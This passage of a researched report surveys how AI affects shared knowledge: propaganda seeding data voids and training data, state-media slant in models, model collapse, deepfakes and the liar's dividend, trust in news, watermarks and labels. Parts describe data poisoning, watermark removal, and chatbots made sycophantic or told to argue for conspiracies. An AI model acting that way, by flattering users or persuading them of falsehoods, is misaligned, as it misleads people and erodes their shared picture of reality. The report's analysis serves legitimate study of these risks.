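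They attribute the citations of Pravda sites to data voids, topics with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate what a search or chatbot finds. Almost all the citations came from narrow questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, on which hardly anyone but Pravda had published the details. If grooming had worked, they argue, the citations would have been spread across all kinds of questions. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, similarly found that AI tools were wrong more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

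But the two explanations overlap. A network that invents a story about an unknown laboratory creates a data void and fills it at the same time, and a chatbot that cites the story has done what the network wanted. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids deliberately. Their evidence counts against the stronger claim that propagandists can change answers on well-covered subjects through volume alone. Even on that point the evidence is limited, because it comes from 13 English-language questions asked on a single day.

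That study mostly concerns retrieval. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined the training route by looking for the network in Common Crawl, a web archive used to train language models. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly release of Common Crawl has roughly two billion pages, so this is still a tiny share, though it could be a large share of what the archive holds on an obscure claim.

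Finding the pages in the archive doesn't show that any model learned them. AI companies filter and deduplicate what they take, and the model DFRLab used for its tests, Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of the Pravda articles. The lab gave the model the opening sentences of older propaganda articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced one article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but it could not reproduce material from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages in 2023. DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" therefore goes beyond its evidence.

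### State media in training data

There is better evidence that models learn from propaganda governments wrote for people. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues gathered about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. They then searched for long overlaps in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl. Over 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

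To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an openly available model whose original training data included little Chinese, on different sets of documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democracy.

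Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They chose 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, and asked commercial models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable to its government the answers in its own language were, compared with the answers in English. This is only a correlation. People may write more warmly about their own country in their own language, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap grows as press freedom falls. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the audit with current models for 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

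The NPR test used only English, so its reassuring result may not hold for someone who asks in Russian or Chinese. The study also gives reason to worry about slant in training data. These articles contain plenty of slant that a fact-checker could not mark as false, and an audit built from debunked claims would not detect it.

### Model collapse

The flawed material discussed so far came from people, even where they used AI to write it. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A company trains a model on human text, the next model learns from the first model's output instead, and the cycle repeats.

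The main cause of model collapse is that each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and the first model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes a thousand documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case the next model can't learn about it, and neither can any later one. Models also make errors because they can't represent every pattern in the data and training methods are imperfect. These errors build up over the generations. Rare material disappears in early collapse, and by late collapse the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

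Shumailov and colleagues found that a small language model, starting with text from Wikipedia, got worse when each new generation was trained on the previous one's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about translations into more than 100 languages. But when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

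Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that replacing all the old data is unrealistic, since human-written text stays on the web when AI text appears. They trained small language models on children's stories over several rounds, either replacing the data with model-generated text each time or adding that text to the existing data. The error grew when they replaced the data but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

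They also proved the difference for linear regression, a simple model that estimates how an output depends on some inputs. The first model estimates the true rule from *T* real data points, with some random error. It then generates outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up:

new estimate = previous estimate + new error

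If the batches accumulate, the dataset in round *n* has *n* batches of equal size, and the new estimate is the average of what each batch would give alone. The earlier batches average out to the previous estimate. The latest batch gives the previous estimate plus a new error, which counts for only one part in *n*:

new estimate = previous estimate + (new error / *n*)

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. With replacement, the expected squared error after *n* rounds is *n* times that of the first round. With accumulation, the multiplier is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The multiplier is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which has no upper limit.

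| Squared error, as a multiple of the first round's | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each batch replaces the last | 10 | 100 | None |
| Growing dataset, synthetic only | 2.93 | 5.19 | None |
| Each batch joins the earlier ones, including the real data | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The assumptions are pessimistic in that nobody adds new human data, so after ten rounds of accumulation only a tenth of the data is real. But an error 55% above the starting point is still a loss. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which models trained on accumulated data did worse than models trained purely on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as an average error that keeps growing, while Shumailov and colleagues are concerned with rare material, which could disappear without changing the average much. In an experiment with images of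 faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between people, but details such as glasses faded.

AI companies also choose their training text, and some use synthetic data on purpose. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which synthetic data that had passed a check worked much better than unchecked data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the benefit depends partly on the checker's bias, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result that biased selection can speed up collapse. Checking is easiest where there is a clear right answer, as in mathematics or code. Where there isn't, a filter could discard accurate text because it is unusual, such as an account of a local dispute.

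A similar loop can form through retrieval, without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a model retrieving documents that contain its own earlier answers, and finds that the model's responses collapse. The paper also notes that a person might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write an article around its list. An AI detector would class the article as human-written even though its substance came from the model.

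### Homogenisation and knowledge collapse

AI can also make people's writing more alike, even when each writer benefits. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from an LLM. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote unaided. Dolezal and colleagues found an effect in the same direction among web pages, but it was small.

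The economist Andrew Peterson calls the long-run danger knowledge collapse. As *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the argument, LLMs tend to produce what is typical of their training data, and people who rely on them mostly see that typical material. It then influences what those people write, and later models learn from their writing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of "the set of information available to humans". This could happen even if all the books and archives survived, because people would stop consulting them.

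This assumes that AI makes typical knowledge so much easier to get than rare knowledge that most people stop looking for the rare kind. If enough researchers, journalists and hobbyists still find it worth the trouble, what they publish keeps the range of available knowledge wide. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) similarly criticizes a related model because its result depends on how much people reduce their own effort when AI can do the work, which the model's creators did not measure. That model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, an assumption the paper describes as increasingly hard to defend.

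A newer simulation, by Collins and colleagues, tests what happens when people can copy from an AI that follows the average of the population. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes this situation as a version of Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of social learning. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, yet a population that adopts it ends up no better off on average, because copiers don't notice when the world has changed. The same happened with AI in the simulation, unless people whose copied answer had failed could override the AI and learn for themselves.

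## Are people losing trust and a shared picture of reality, and what protects them?

Convincing fakes can give people a reason to reject true evidence. Once the public knows about deepfakes (AI-forged audio, images or video), a person caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called this the liar's dividend. Warning people about deepfakes can make that claim more plausible.

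### The liar's dividend

In September 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already indicated that the video was real and showed a contractor at work. According to the Associated Press, he added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

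This shows that politicians have noticed the excuse, but not that it works. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether it does in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant saw a real story about a politician who had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation, arguing either that nobody can tell what is true any more or that opponents were out to get them. In the two experiments that compared text with video, these replies raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when the story was in text. In the first of these two experiments, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

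The replies mostly failed when participants saw the scandal on video. In February 2021 neither reply helped, but in November 2022 the one that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. Greater awareness may explain the change, but the second experiment also ran just after an election and recruited participants through a different company. Both experiments predate today's video generators, so video probably gives less protection now.

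It is also unclear how much of the liar's dividend depends on AI. Politicians were calling true stories "fake news" before ChatGPT existed, and Schiff and colleagues found only that the tactic worked at least as well as a plain denial. Falsely calling a story fake did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal and generally left trust in the media unchanged. Some supporters may have wanted a reason to stay loyal. In a further experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

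*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) also suggests that political loyalty affects whether people trust a recording more than technical doubt does. The study examined comments on a forged recording from 2024 in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it clashed with their politics, and some believed the recording but rejected the story that came with it.

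In court, claiming that a recording is forged can help the defence even if the claim doesn't persuade the judges, presumably because the prosecution must spend time and money proving that the recording is genuine. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio.

### Trust in the news

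The Reuters Institute at Oxford asks people in dozens of countries each year whether they trust most news most of the time. In its *Digital News Report*, the share who said they do fell from 44% in 2021 to 42% in early 2022 and 40% in 2023. Half of that fall came before ChatGPT's release, and the share stayed at 40% through 2025 while AI text spread across the web.

We can't tell from this trend whether AI has damaged trust. Trust was unusually high during the pandemic, and it also responds to elections, wars and politicians' attacks on journalists. AI could have lowered trust while something else raised it. A survey of different people each year can't separate these influences.

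The surveys show more clearly what people think of AI as a source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports from the 2026 edition that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, and that 44% of those users trust AI-generated news. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, which covers nine countries, the figure is 72%. The surveys cover different countries and may have worded the question differently, so the gap doesn't show a change in opinion.

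Many people use AI without thinking it especially reliable. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 64% of users chose speed and ease as a main reason for using it, while 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. People are much warier of news made by AI. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19% with news made by AI with some human oversight.

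An experiment can get closer to cause and effect. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) gave 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* one of two picture quizzes. Half had to say which pictures were AI-generated, and the rest had to say where photographs were taken. Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

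The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in every news source, including the newspaper. Trust fell only slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations in the July 2026 results and 0.1 in an earlier summary. Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days. After five months, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4% of the other group. Campante and colleagues suggest that fakes make a careful newspaper more valuable, even to readers who trust it slightly less, because fakes damage its competitors more.

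This is good evidence against the idea that doubt must end in reality apathy. But about 94% of participants already subscribed to a respected newspaper, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers showed no change. The experiment can't show what someone would do who trusts no newspaper and so has nowhere comparable to turn. In a follow-up with a different sample in February 2026, the quiz had no lasting effect on concern.

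### Filter bubbles and fragmentation

Falling trust is different from fragmentation, in which groups come to accept different facts. Fragmentation is usually attributed to filter bubbles created by algorithms, an explanation that researchers working with Meta tested during the 2020 US election by changing what consenting users saw for three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a treatment group in a sample of more than 23,000 people. They found no measurable effect on hostility towards the other party, extremity of opinion or belief in false claims. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People spent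 less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to show less untrustworthy news, so the algorithmic feed in the comparison contained less of it than usual. Three months may also be too short to undo views formed over many years.

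Newer experiments on X, which researchers ran without the company's help, do find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), a browser extension used an LLM to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. Over ten days, this changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed moved users who had previously used the chronological one towards more conservative positions on some issues. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had introduced them to. Neither switching it on nor switching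 it off significantly affected hostility between the parties.

Feeds can therefore influence opinions, but these experiments offer little support for the theory that they do so by isolating people from opposing views. Most of the experiments measured feelings and policy opinions, and people can differ on these while agreeing on the facts.

A chatbot could isolate people more completely than a feed because it writes a different answer for each person and nobody else sees it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them, mainly because those chatbots presented facts on only one side. Challenging chatbots had the opposite effect,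 but people enjoyed them less. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to behave this way, so the result is better evidence of what personalisation could do than of what ordinary chatbots do now.

### The sceptical case

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Their argument covers the quantity, quality and personalization of false content.

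They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already held far more of it than anyone could read, yet most people saw little. Those who sought it out were a small group with strong political views or little trust in institutions. *Echoes of Doubt* also notes that people encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed, despite high public concern. If demand is the limit, new false articles mostly compete with old ones for the same readers.

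This part of the argument is stronger for articles that people must choose to read than for AI answers they didn't ask for. Three years later, Simon reported that 57% of people in the nine-country survey had seen an AI-generated answer or summary in the past week. Someone who searches for a reliable answer and gets a wrong summary wasn't looking for misinformation. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, search summaries did worse than chatbots.

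On quality, Simon and his co-authors reply that propagandists could already make convincing fakes, but often didn't bother because a real photograph with a false caption works well enough. AI images have improved greatly since 2023, as the German quiz shows. But an undetectable fake has little extra effect if people judge it by its source and their politics, as they did in Sudan. The larger danger is probably to genuine evidence, because people can no longer defend a real recording by saying it looks too realistic to be fake.

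The sceptics point to earlier research in which personalising political messages added little, and to the cost of reaching people at all. The largest test, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), supports the first point. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 LLMs, and personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. However, a smaller debate experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), found a large advantage for personalising.

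But Hackenburg and colleagues' results still give reason to take AI persuasion seriously. Their models were over 40% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and a substantial part of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims, and the training and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The sceptics can reply that the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot about politics, whereas in ordinary life a propagandist would first have to get people to start the conversation. This is easier for a company whose chatbot people already use every day.

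*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argued that AI had not had the dramatic effects on the 2024 elections that many had predicted. That is reasonable evidence against sudden, decisive deception, but weaker evidence against slow changes in trust, which an election result would not reveal.

### Watermarks, provenance and labels

One way to protect trust is to mark AI content when a system creates it, so that nobody has to guess later. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a simple method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule based on the previous word divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The model then slightly favours green words. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count the green words. In human text about half are green, so for a text of *T* words with *G*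 green ones, the evidence for a watermark is

z = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

If 140 of 200 words are green, z is about 5.7, and the odds of this by chance are less than one in ten million. If 14 of 20 are green, the proportion is the same, but about 6% of human texts would reach it by chance, so the method needs fairly long texts. Paraphrasing or translating replaces the chosen words and weakens the mark, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the mark out.

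Image and video watermarks are tiny changes to the pixels. They usually survive cropping and compression, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* that adding noise to an image and having another model reconstruct it can remove the mark.

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited. The main standard, C2PA, includes a digital fingerprint of the content, so software can detect if someone has altered the file without updating the record. The metadata can also help counter the liar's dividend, where people dismiss real evidence as fake. A news photographer can use it to show that a picture came from a particular camera at a particular time, but it can't show that the scene wasn't staged.

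The record of a file's origin is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms remove metadata from uploads. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. A missing record is therefore almost no help in judging whether a file is genuine.

Three sets of rules now require such marks:

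| Rules | Main requirements | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI companies must add machine-readable marks to generated text, images, audio and video. Users of AI must disclose deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. | 2 August 2026; generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks |
| China's labelling measures | AI content needs labels that people can see or hear, as well as marks in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the marks and flag suspected AI content. | 1 September 2025 |
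| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers with over a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer a visible label and provide a free detection tool. | 2 August 2026; large platforms must show provenance data from January 2027 |

California's law doesn't cover text, which makes up most of what content farms publish. The EU requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption is sensible for a newspaper that uses AI to polish its reporting, but a content farm's owner could also claim it after a very light check.

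Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the US and the UK. An AI label lowered belief in a headline whether it was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Toff and Simon (2023) found that people trusted news articles less when a label said AI had produced them, even though they did not judge the articles less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources largely removed this effect. A label that says only "made with AI" may therefore be less useful than one that also lets readers check the sources.

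Training people to spot fakes doesn't have to create the same general suspicion. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The best lesson improved their recognition of deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. But the visible clues that such lessons rely on will become rarer as generators improve.

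### Using AI to strengthen shared knowledge

AI's ability to produce many relevant claims quickly can also help correct false beliefs. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims as true.

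Most corrections don't address a believer's own reasons, which may explain why the chatbot's worked better. However, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that an LLM told to argue for conspiracy theories could raise belief in them about as much as one arguing against them lowered it, so the benefit depends on who sets the chatbot's instructions.

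AI can also help people who disagree find a position they share. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tests a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts several joint statements. It predicts how each member would rank them, puts forward the one with the broadest support, and revises it after the members criticise it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Agreement on a statement isn't evidence that it is true, so the system is more useful for questions of policy than for disputes over facts.

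X uses a system called Community Notes to add corrections to posts. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since 2025 X has also let AI programs write notes, while people still rate them. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) used an LLM to combine several existing notes into one that people across the political spectrum were likely to accept. Participants preferred the result to the best human note about three quarters of the time. AI could produce such notes much faster than volunteers, but the volunteers would then have far more to rate, and a well-written note could win broad approval without being accurate.
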